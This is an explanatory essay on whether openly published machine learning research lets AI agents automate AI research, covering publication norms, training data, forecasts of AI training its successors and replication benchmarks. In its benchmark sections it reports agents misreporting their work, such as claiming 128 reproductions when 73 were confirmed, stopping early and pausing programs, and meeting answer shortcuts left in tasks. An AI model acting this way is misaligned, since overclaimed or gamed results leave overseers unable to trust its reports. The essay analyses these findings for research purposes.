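# Does publishing AI research enable AI systems to automate AI research?

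## What machine learning publishes and how AI systems use it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which researchers build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Its best-known products are language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that learn by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. Most papers in the field are free to read, and many authors also put their code online. Developers train language models on this literature along with the rest of the web, and a model with a search tool can look up more of it while it works.

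Language models have also begun to do AI research. They write the code for experiments, run the experiments and draft papers about the results. Whether open publication makes this possible depends on whether papers contain the ideas an AI system would need, and on what else it would need that no paper can supply. The first step is to look at what a research project consists of and how much of it is made public.

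### The steps of a research project

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field and describes the usual project. Researchers train a model with familiar techniques but change one thing, measure it on standard tasks against similar models, and write up the difference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Choosing a question at the start and scaling up at the end bring the total to six steps. An invented project shows what each step involves.

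Suppose two researchers want to make language models cheaper to train. That goal is too broad to test, so they ask whether a model needs to train on all of its text. They devise a skipping rule, in which the training program checks how well the model already predicts each passage and skips the easiest ones, so that computing time goes to text the model can still learn from. To implement the rule, they modify an existing training program and debug it. Then they train two small models that are identical except that one uses the rule.

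The rule makes the model worse. The researchers look at what the program kept and find that much of it is junk, such as spam and garbled tables, which no model could predict. They amend the rule to drop the hardest passages too, try a dozen thresholds, and repeat the best one from different random starting points in case it won by luck. Now the model matches the ordinary one with a fifth less computing. They still have to find out whether the saving holds in a model a hundred times larger, where a run is too expensive to repeat.

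Real projects follow the same pattern, but with much more testing and debugging in the middle. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a fairly small language model. The team's standard test took a day and a half on eight chips, or roughly 290 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The team ran more than 100 trials, but still had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) because of a problem the trials had missed. Trials and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The team found that it could safely discard a change that hurt a small model, but a change that helped one still needed testing closer to full size.

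### What researchers release and what they leave out

Publication norms are the field's customs about what researchers release and how soon. The main custom is to send a short paper, typically around eight pages, to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where other researchers review it. Authors often also post the paper as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive, before the conference decides whether to accept it. Shevlane points out that nobody owns the ideas in such a paper. Other researchers may use them as they like, and the authors can ask only for a citation.

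Machine learning researchers customarily share more than text. They commonly put their code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and NeurIPS asks for the code behind a paper's main results. Other researchers also expect authors to share new datasets and, when a model would cost too much to retrain, its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. These customs are not rules, and people break them. Google and Facebook researchers have long used some in-house datasets that they do not share, and the leading AI companies have become more guarded about their methods generally.

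By these customs, the two researchers would release a paper with the final skipping rule, its thresholds and a table of results, and probably the code for the version that worked. They would most likely leave out the first version and the eleven losing thresholds, since published reports "only show what worked", as Hugging Face puts it. They would most likely also leave out the script they wrote to spot junk and the exact recipe for cleaning and mixing their text. They might not explain why they tried the thresholds they did, even if the reason was that similar ones had once worked for a colleague.

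In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much papers leave out. They took 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing 23 ICML 2024 papers and checked each against the text of the relevant paper. The text fully specified 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing settings, such as how fast the model should learn, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Released code can fill some of the gaps, since the count covers only the papers. Others are tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down or cannot fully write down.

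The same team built a fuller record that keeps the code, settings, failed attempts and raw results in a form an AI system can search. With it, models answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4% with the ordinary paper and code. Their success rate at reproducing the work rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Better organisation may account for part of both gains, but the difference between them suggests that a model can have access to most of the facts about an experiment and still fail to carry it out.

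### Where the customs came from

In 2000 the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, which the commercial publisher Kluwer sold to institutions for about $1,000 a year. Articles could take up to a year to appear in print, and Kluwer did not let authors post them on their own web pages. That year Leslie Kaelbling of MIT founded a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). In 2001 about two-thirds of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board resigned to support JMLR, which soon became the field's leading journal. In 2007 JMLR began hosting conference and workshop proceedings online and opened a section for open-source software. The major conferences also let anyone read their papers for free.

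arXiv added speed. Bengio, in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, gives it much of the credit for how quickly results now spread. The reformers of 2001 were thinking of human readers, and hoped that a statistician in Mongolia might make the next breakthrough once the papers were free. But free papers are also the easiest ones for a company to collect in bulk. When the Allen Institute for AI gathered academic documents to train a language model, its crawler did not go around paywalls.

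### Three routes from a paper to an AI system

One way AI systems use published research is as training data. Many companies keep the makeup of their training text private, but the Allen Institute published its own in *Olmo 3* (2025). Pretraining, the first and largest training run, used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 13.6% came from academic PDFs in all fields, 6.89% from code on GitHub, and 0.86% from arXiv papers. The team had to use the arXiv collection more than twice over to reach that 0.86%.

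Training adjusts a model's parameters to predict text better, rather than storing copies of these papers, so a model tends to learn an idea that thousands of people discuss more reliably than a threshold given in one appendix. If the skipping rule became widely discussed, a later model might suggest it unprompted but get the details wrong. Training on more academic text also doesn't always improve a model. Hugging Face notes that arXiv papers can even hurt the performance of small models, and attributes this to the papers' narrow, specialised style.

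A model's training data also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing written is included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 for a model released on September 1, 2026, so the gap between the end of the data and the release can be as short as two or three months. Anthropic also uses a stricter "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the reliable cutoff at February 2025 and the end of the training data at July 2025. A model's knowledge of a paper from the last months before its training data ends may therefore be limited.

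A paper can also reach a model while it is working, when a person puts the paper in the prompt or the model finds it by searching. The cutoff then no longer matters, and the model has the exact thresholds in its input. This is how a research agent normally gets its literature. A research agent is a language model with tools that plans, writes code, runs experiments and reports on them. Its scaffold is the software that gives it the tools, instructions and a work loop. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026), the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes trying the simplest version, in which he gave a coding agent a few seed papers and a generic outline of the research process. After a few hours on a machine with AI chips, the agent could produce a plausible submission to a workshop, a less selective kind of venue. This is one person's informal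 experience, and he doesn't report how often the agent failed. Raffel sees an indirect sign of the wider effect in the rise in submissions to NeurIPS, from around 20,000 in 2025 to around 40,000 in 2026, though that figure also includes people who just write faster with AI help.

In the remaining, less obvious route, developers turn papers into training exercises. Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behaviour and skills. In one common form, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. This requires many tasks that a program can grade. *PaperGym* (2026), a method for training models to plan research, is based on the observation that millions of papers already record realistic problems and their solutions.

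*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 papers into 310 tasks by blacking out one results figure at a time. The agent receives the rest of the paper, an hour, and a seventh of a chip, and must run an experiment that regenerates the figure. Another model grades the attempt and checks whether the agent cheated. The team trained a mid-sized model on the machine learning tasks and let it use a much larger coding agent as a tool. On papers from other sciences, which it had not trained on, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than the coding agent working alone. The team observes that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, which is useful here because the agent has to practice working out what the paper leaves unsaid.

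*Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) did this on a larger scale and with no human checking. Its system chose 1,000 papers from 124,816 recent ones, selecting those that were good and needed little compute to test. It rebuilt each paper's method in miniature and set the result as the score to beat. The median paper took less than half a GPU-hour. The researchers then trained a small model on records of earlier attempts and their measured results to propose research ideas. One fixed, stronger model carried out the ideas on ten held-out papers. On their scale, 0 means no better than the published method, and 100 is the typical size of a frontier model's score. The small model's median idea scored 41 before the training and 106 after it. The test covered only ten scaled-down problems, and because the system favoured papers that needed little compute, the results don't show whether the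 skill carries over to papers that need more.

An exercise built on the skipping paper would supply the text, the small model and the saving to beat, but could keep the rule hidden. A model that practised on it might never learn the rule, but it would get better at finding rules like it. That skill is part of what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth trying.

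### Three claims in one question

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work, and it comes in degrees. Chan and colleagues describe a range from a person who uses a model only to suggest hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that carries out every step. Automation is full when the work needs no human from the idea to the improved model, and partial otherwise. If an agent codes and runs the skipping experiment while the two researchers choose the question and decide whether to scale up, the automation is partial. Raffel's agent covers more of the steps, but its work ends in a workshop paper, and somebody still has to judge whether anything in the paper is worth using in a large model.

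To ask whether publishing AI research enables its automation is to run together three claims:

- Published work is sufficient. With the public record, and chips to run experiments on, AI systems could automate AI research without any knowledge that researchers have kept to themselves.
- Published work is necessary. Without the public record, AI systems could not automate AI research.
- Each further paper speeds automation. It arrives sooner if researchers publish one more paper than if they do not.

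Each can be true when another is false. Suppose an agent reads the skipping paper, rebuilds the rule and gets the full saving. The paper was sufficient for this one small advance. Now suppose an agent at another company, which has never seen the paper, tries sixty ways of choosing training text over a weekend and finds that the skipping rule works best. The paper was therefore not necessary, but it saved the first agent a weekend of work.

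In another version of this case, the paper is necessary but not sufficient. No agent finds the rule without it, and an agent that has it builds the rule but gets a worse model, because the two researchers had cleaned their text in a way they did not think worth mentioning.

Whether a paper speeds up automation is a separate question from whether published research is sufficient for full automation. A paper might save an agent two weeks on a project that still needs a person to pick the question. Publication would then speed up partial automation but be far from sufficient for full automation. Or the public record might already be sufficient, and one more paper might add nothing, either because five earlier papers contain nearly the same idea or because the agent already has two hundred untested ideas and only enough chips to test ten.

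Only the claim about speed bears on whether to post a single preprint, since doing so adds just one paper to the record. The necessity claim matters for the proposal that the whole field stop publishing. Even that would not remove the papers that went into Olmo 3, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

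## The argument that published ideas are enough, and where it can fail

The case for thinking that published work is sufficient runs roughly as follows:

1. Most progress in AI comes from recombining known methods, scaling them up and fixing what breaks.
2. Researchers have published those methods.
3. Language models have learned the methods in training, or can look them up.
4. Research agents can do the engineering that turns a method into a working system.
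5. Therefore research agents can carry on AI research without people.

The claim about where progress comes from depends both on how many improvements are new ideas and on whether the rest rely on them. Suppose a new model includes a hundred improvements, 97 of them adjustments like the skipping rule and three of them new ideas. An agent that can only adjust and recombine would achieve most of the progress if the 97 would have worked without the three. If the three made the 97 possible, the agent would achieve only the progress that the old ideas allow.

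The claim about publication holds only if the public record describes the methods behind good current models in enough detail to rebuild them, or at least for an agent to work out the rest. The claim that models have learned these methods requires that they can think to use them as well as recall them. A model that can explain the skipping rule when asked might still not suggest it when told only that training costs too much. An agent doing the engineering also has to recognize when a result deserves a second look. An agent could have tested the first version of the skipping rule without bugs, reported that skipping easy text doesn't work, and never looked at the junk that explained the failure.

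Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. There are far more ways to combine known methods than anyone could test, so a person or an AI system has to choose which ones to test, and running the tests requires chips.

### Clark's forecast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for much of this in May 2026 in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter about AI research. He gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave a 30% chance for 2027. He thought a demonstration on a smaller model could come within a year or two, since frontier models cost far more and take the work of many people.

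Clark reasoned mainly from papers and the products that AI companies had released. He used this public information as evidence of what AI systems can do, but he doesn't claim that they could do AI research from public information alone. His forecast would come true if an Anthropic model trained its successor with the help of Anthropic's private code and its staff's notes, but that wouldn't show whether published information is enough.

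He concludes from the public evidence that the capabilities needed to automate AI engineering already exist. He cites AI systems' rising scores on tests of fixing software, reproducing papers and speeding up training code, along with agents that supervise other agents. He thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate.

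The answer depends partly on whether AI research is closer to discovering general relativity or to building with Lego, a question Clark raises. General relativity was a new way of thinking about gravity, whereas a Lego model is a new arrangement of standard pieces. Clark thinks most AI research is like Lego. Occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field. His examples are the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Between such ideas, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. Much of the remaining work is running known experiments with different settings, and software can choose some of those settings too.

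Clark concedes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but says it may not need to, because even an uncreative system could advance itself by the Lego route, only more slowly. Yet he also thinks AI research needs some creativity, which is why he doesn't expect full automation in 2027. His evidence that AI is becoming creative is much weaker than his evidence about engineering. In one project he cites, mathematicians set a Gemini model to work on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought interesting. Move 37, a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, is still the standard example of a flash of insight by AI, which he counts as a weak sign against AI creativity.

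Part of this imbalance comes from what researchers choose to measure. *Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* points out that there are many benchmarks for engineering skill but few for research taste. Forecasters who start from benchmarks will therefore know most about the part of research that is easiest to score.

### Later statements and replies

Clark has not changed the date. Days after the essay, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up. Later that month, in an Oxford lecture he published in *Import AI 458* (2026), he again gave December 2028 as the date for AI systems that can design their own successors.

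Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, is more careful about invention. Favaro and Clark count writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. They count deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next as research. They report that Anthropic's model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained when it had to choose the goal. They write that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can close those gaps. They add that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could concentrate on setting directions, and each person could steer far more work. This is a reasonable argument that partial automation speeds up research, but it doesn't show that research can be fully automated, because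 people would still be choosing the direction.

The same essay describes a test of judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a further 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

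Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, objected to Clark's essay on this point. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not to match senior scientists' taste, creativity or ability to plan a coherent long-term agenda.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested this more directly. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that they could neither remember the answers nor find them online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model has seen before. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they did all the engineering without human help. The researchers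 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both.

The team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats and carried on. So these agents could come up with ideas, but failed mostly at judging them and sticking with the good ones. The team members disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

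In *Import AI 467*, Clark called the result "somewhat bearish" for short timelines. In the same issue, he reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By the autumn, he wrote in *Import AI 480* that it was fast becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. Results like these make it hard to maintain that AI systems can only rearrange what they have read, and Clark's concession in May now looks too strong for mathematics. AI research differs in two ways. The model had existing problems to work on, whereas someone trying to improve a language model has to find the problem first. Testing an answer may also take a month on thousands of chips, far more than it takes to check a proof.

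### Where the argument can fail

A model may know a concept and still be unable to use it. Liu and colleagues measured a gap between answering questions about a piece of research and reproducing it, which is some evidence of this. To test this further, researchers could give an agent only a problem, such as the cost of training, and see whether it thinks of a suitable published method. They could then name the method and see whether the agent can make it work. An agent that succeeds only after being told the method has trouble recognising when an idea applies, while one that explains the method correctly but still can't build it has trouble with execution. The objection would be much weaker if agents succeeded when given only the problem, or if practice closed the gap.

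Published work may also leave out what makes a method work. How much this matters depends on whether an agent can recover the missing part by trial and error. An agent can easily recover a missing threshold by trying a dozen values overnight. An experienced researcher's reason for distrusting a result that looks good is harder to recover, because an agent that lacks the reason has no cause to look for it. Comparing agents that have only the paper with agents that can also question its authors would show how much the text omits. The objection would be stronger if the authors' answers made a large difference, and weaker if agents with only the paper caught up after a few small experiments.

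Testing ideas also takes chips. An agent may have far more good ideas than it has chips to test them, and it must use some of those chips to check whether gains on small models hold nearer full size, as Hugging Face had to do. This doesn't refute the claim that published ideas are enough, because that claim assumes the AI system has the chips. But it does challenge the assumption that ideas are the main thing in short supply. Favaro and Clark come close to agreeing in *When AI builds itself*. They describe large-scale research progress as mostly a matter of tools and resources, and they list a shortage of chips or energy among the things that could stall it.

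Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much such a bottleneck can matter. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents do half of the work a hundred times faster, but the other half consists of waiting for training runs, the project goes only about twice as fast. If they can speed up nine-tenths of the work that much, it goes about nine times as fast. An experiment could test which case is closer to the truth by giving some agents twice the chips and others a better library of papers. If the extra chips helped a great deal and the extra papers hardly at all, the objection would be right. The objection would be weaker if agents learned to get the same answers from much smaller experiments.

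The most basic objection is that the next advance may need a concept nobody has published. How serious this is depends on what counts as a new concept. The transformer is Clark's example of a field-changing idea, but its main component, a mechanism called attention, was already used in translation systems. Its inventors kept attention and removed the step-by-step processing around it. Seen that way, the transformer was a recombination that an agent with the older papers might have found if it had chosen to run that experiment. So the objection holds only if the next advance needs an idea that no amount of combining and testing published ones would produce in a reasonable time.

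If an agent produced such an idea from older literature and the field adopted it, that would be strong evidence against the objection. The objection would gain support if agents had ample chips but made smaller and smaller gains until a person supplied a new idea and progress picked up again. Clark accepts a version of this test. He writes that if full automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency that human invention will have to fix. A missed date alone wouldn't prove that, though, because a shortage of chips or a decision to keep people in charge could also cause a delay. Even if the objection is right, automated research could progress for a long time before stalling, because by Favaro and Clark's account, ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart.

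### When the reader of a paper is a machine

What developers should publish is a separate question from whether AI systems can use published research, and people were arguing about it well before any agent could read a paper. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement over openness both inside and outside the AI safety community. Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated publication as a choice and asked how it affects the speed of AI development and the competition between developers.

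Bostrom expected publishing to have a modest effect on the speed of progress. Sharing results lets more people use them and saves researchers from duplicating each other's work. But companies that can't profit from their own discoveries may spend less on research. He thought a single developer who chose to publish more would probably speed up progress, while a rule that pushed every developer to publish could speed it up or slow it down.

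He was more concerned about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the lead. A leading developer that wanted to pause for six months to make a system safe might then be overtaken by a less careful one.

Bostrom also considered how ideas pass between developers. Copying a published idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first keeps an advantage for a while. This is one reason companies may still do research that they share openly. Another is that original research builds what economists call absorptive capacity, the skill a company needs to keep up with the latest work. Ideas also spread when staff and interns move between employers.

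Much of this changes when an AI system reads the paper. An agent that can rebuild a method from its paper in an afternoon cuts the originator's head start to almost nothing. AI systems also read much faster than people. In his Oxford lecture, Clark described asking an AI system for 20 more graphs of AI progress like the ones it had already made for him. It read a few hundred papers and did in minutes what he says would have taken him weeks, and some of the graphs drew on papers he had never seen. A company could also get part of its absorptive capacity by paying for access to a model, which has already learned much of the literature. It could not get all of it this way if making a method work takes know-how that papers omit. Engineers still take that know-how with them when they change jobs, but a model that learns only from public text won't pick it up.

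Publishing ideas also has a feedback effect that Bostrom didn't need to consider. A person who reads the skipping paper can apply its rule to one or two projects, but a model that learns the rule in training can apply it in every project that anyone uses the model for, including work on the next model.

AI research agents that read published papers could reverse part of Bostrom's conclusion about competition. In his account, developers who shared the same ideas still differed in computing power. With research agents, computing power also determines how many researchers a developer has, because each agent runs on chips. Bostrom imagined a race won by whoever adds a single final insight to a shared body of published ideas. A group's chance of winning would then be roughly proportional to its size, which would give small groups better odds than if everyone worked in secret. But if agents do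 the searching, a group's effective size depends on how many agents it can run. A company with ten times the chips could have ten times as many agents search the same free papers, and still have more chips left to test what they find.

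## Can agents turn published work into working systems?

Replication means obtaining a paper's reported result again, either by running the original code or by rebuilding the method from the text. The argument that published ideas are enough assumes that research agents can do the engineering, and replication tests this directly. Replication benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the original work the agent starts with.

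### Running the authors' code

CORE-Bench, a benchmark released in September 2024, provides the most evidence on this question. Each task consists of the code and data behind a published paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about its output. On the hardest level, it gets only the authors' introductory notes as instructions, so it must work out which software to install and which script to run. The best score on that level rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to about 95.5% in December 2025.

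Scores that high can mean that agents have mastered the task or that the test is flawed. To find out which, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the agents' logs. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a file in the folder that already contained the answer. They repaired the test and added ten new tasks. The best agent then solved all 39, and several others missed only one, so the shortcuts don't explain the high scores. The results depended heavily on the scaffold, though. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

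The same team ran a small randomised trial to see whether this helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each worked on five papers with an agent and five without any generative AI. The unaided sessions took 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did. In 19 of the 25 aided sessions, the agent did all the work itself. The trial measured time but not whether the results were right, and its participants were also its authors. But together with the benchmark scores, it is good evidence that agents can do most of the work of running released code.

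### Filling gaps in the code

An agent that can run a program may still be unable to write it. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark that tests agents on writing part of a program. They took the working code of four machine learning papers and deleted some of its functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), which averaged 26 lines each. The agent received the remaining code, the commands for running the experiments and the paper without its numerical results. To pass, it had to rewrite the missing functions so that every experiment that used them gave results within 5% of the original.

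With one function missing, the best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most models passed almost none. Scores fall partly because the agent has to get every missing function right. If it has a 36.5% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of getting two right is 0.365², or about 13%, and its chance of getting five right is under 1%. An agent with a 95% chance per function would get all five right 77% of the time, so gains in reliability on single functions can turn near-total failure into frequent success. The best agent here ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

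The team also hid the paper from some agents. With one function missing, agents running GPT-4o passed almost as many tasks without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because the surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. The code was public, so the model may also have remembered some of it. With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed every task, so the text of a paper matters most when its code is missing.

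Being able to run the code mattered too. More than two-thirds of agents' first attempts crashed, and GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and could not go back and debug.

### Working from the paper alone

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents none of the original code. It uses 20 papers that ICML selected for special presentation in 2024. For each one, the agent gets the paper and a note from its authors clarifying ambiguous points. The agent can search the web but may not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It must write all the code for the experiments and one script that runs everything. The graders then run that script on a fresh machine.

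The grading scheme is a tree that starts with the replication of the whole paper and splits it into its main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 trees end in a total of 8,316 items, each of which an AI grader passes or fails. For some items the grader checks whether the code looks right, for some whether it ran, and for some whether the result matches the paper. Each item is weighted by importance, with the weights for a paper adding up to 1, and the paper's score is the total weight of the items passed. An agent can therefore earn a good deal of credit for code that looks right and runs, without reproducing a single result.

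In April 2025, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agents' scripts ran for only five and a half minutes on average, although the graders allowed twelve hours, so many of the scripts must have skipped or shrunk the training.

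In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team reported a PaperBench score of 93.0 for its model Qwen3.8-Max. It is tempting to set this beside the 21.0%, but the two numbers come from different tests. Qwen used a cheaper version called Code-Dev, in which the grader reads the code and nobody runs it. The matching figure from 2025 is o1's 43.4%. Even so, agents went in 16 months from writing less than half of the required code to writing nearly all of it, at least as far as an AI grader can tell from reading. (The grader changed as well, so the comparison is rough.)

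Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code without running it, are a poor guide to scores on the full PaperBench. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.48, between o1's scores on the two. Recent scores on the full version are scarce, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) included three PaperBench papers in a study of whether agents can keep to a requested working time. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 35.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.8%. Qwen reports a Code-Dev score of 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three papers is a very small sample, and the *AgentTime* scores probably understate what the agents can do, because some runs had a requested time of only five minutes. But short runs alone are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points for the same model.

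According to The Decoder's 2026 article on Qwen3.8-Max, the Qwen team gave its model a paper on choosing training data for reasoning, but no starting code. Over about five days, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. Qwen picked this example to show off its model, so it shows that such a replication is possible, but not how often one succeeds.

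### Matching the paper's main number

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can reproduce a paper's central result. The study used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and, for each one, chose the least compute-intensive experiment that supports the paper's central claim. One paper, for example, reports 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent had to run its own experiment and come within a preset margin of that figure. It had the paper, whatever the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

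To build the benchmark, the team had to find out what authors release, so their work is also a useful check on publication norms. An AI classifier examined a sample of 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers and fully verified 687 of them. About 77% of those had released their code, and 33% had released their model weights too. Another 13% had released no code, 5% depended on something that outsiders could not freely get, and 5% had no experiments to repeat. An earlier count found code for 19.5% of papers at three 2024 conferences, but it included only code linked in the abstract.

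| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rate in the first two rows, with 14 of 34 papers (41%) and 9 of 33 (27%). Without code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best rate, with 5 of 33 to DeepSeek's 4 (12%). Each agent tried each paper once, so a difference of a paper or two means little. DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12% is too big to be chance, but the drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. The four agents together reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. Weighting DeepSeek's rates by how common each kind of release is gives about 30% for a typical NeurIPS paper with experiments that an outsider could repeat, though the benchmark leaves out papers that need more than 96 GPU-hours.

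The best agent failed on most of the papers for which it had the code and everything else it needed. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write code for the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment. In others it measured the wrong model or dataset from the paper's release, and the two stronger agents did this about as often as the two weaker ones. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the paper.

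In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but did not match the paper's reported result. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so the mismatch could come from the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper itself. People also fail to reproduce many papers when they don't have the original code.

In 58 of the 73 successful attempts, by contrast, the agent ran the authors' main script. When agents had to rebuild part of a method, the successful ones checked that part against a figure in the paper before running the full experiment.

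Lack of computing power did not cause the failures, though it may matter in larger projects. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget. Agents made 48 attempts at the 12 papers that required the most computing power, and succeeded once while using 6.2% of the available GPU-hours. Many agents stopped because they wrongly thought they had finished. Agents reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. DeepSeek instead reported too few, claiming 19 successes when the grader confirmed 27.

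Telling an agent to keep working does not always prevent it from stopping early. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, GPT-6 Astra kept to the requested time better than the other agents, but in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then paused the program.

### How 93 and 15 can both be true

Much of the difference between Qwen's 93 and RECLAIM's 15% comes from the scoring rules, as the invented skipping paper can show. Suppose an agent has only that paper's text. It writes the whole experiment correctly, except that it drops entire documents where the researchers dropped passages, and then trains all the required models. Its version of the rule beats ordinary training, but it saves 12% of the computing instead of 20%, and the saving varies a lot between random starting points.

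PaperBench's weights differ from paper to paper. Suppose in this example the code is worth 50% of the marks, running it 20%, and the results 30%.

| Part of the grade | Items passed | Marks on full PaperBench | Marks on Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 of 10 | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Running it | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | not graded |
| Results | 1 of 3 | 10 of 30 | not graded |
| Total | | 75% | 90% |

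RECLAIM's rule sets one target, a saving of 20%, and perhaps anything from 18% to 22% would count. The agent got 12%, so it failed. If it did equally well on every paper, it would average 90% on Code-Dev and 75% on full PaperBench, but its success rate on RECLAIM would be zero. The mistake about documents and passages accounts for the whole shortfall on all three measures.

Real agents show the same gap. *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, applies both rules to the same attempts at 93 papers, most of them in fields such as photonics, chemistry and materials science. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.08% of the marks on average, but it exceeded 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 papers (14%). Work in those fields needs specialised simulation software, so the scores may not carry over to machine learning, but they show that a frontier model can score well under one rule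 and badly under the other on the same work.

Neither scoring rule suits every purpose. A company that wants cheaper training would benefit from the agent's 12% saving, which an all-or-nothing score doesn't count. But Code-Dev would still have given the agent 90% if the same mistake had eliminated the entire saving.

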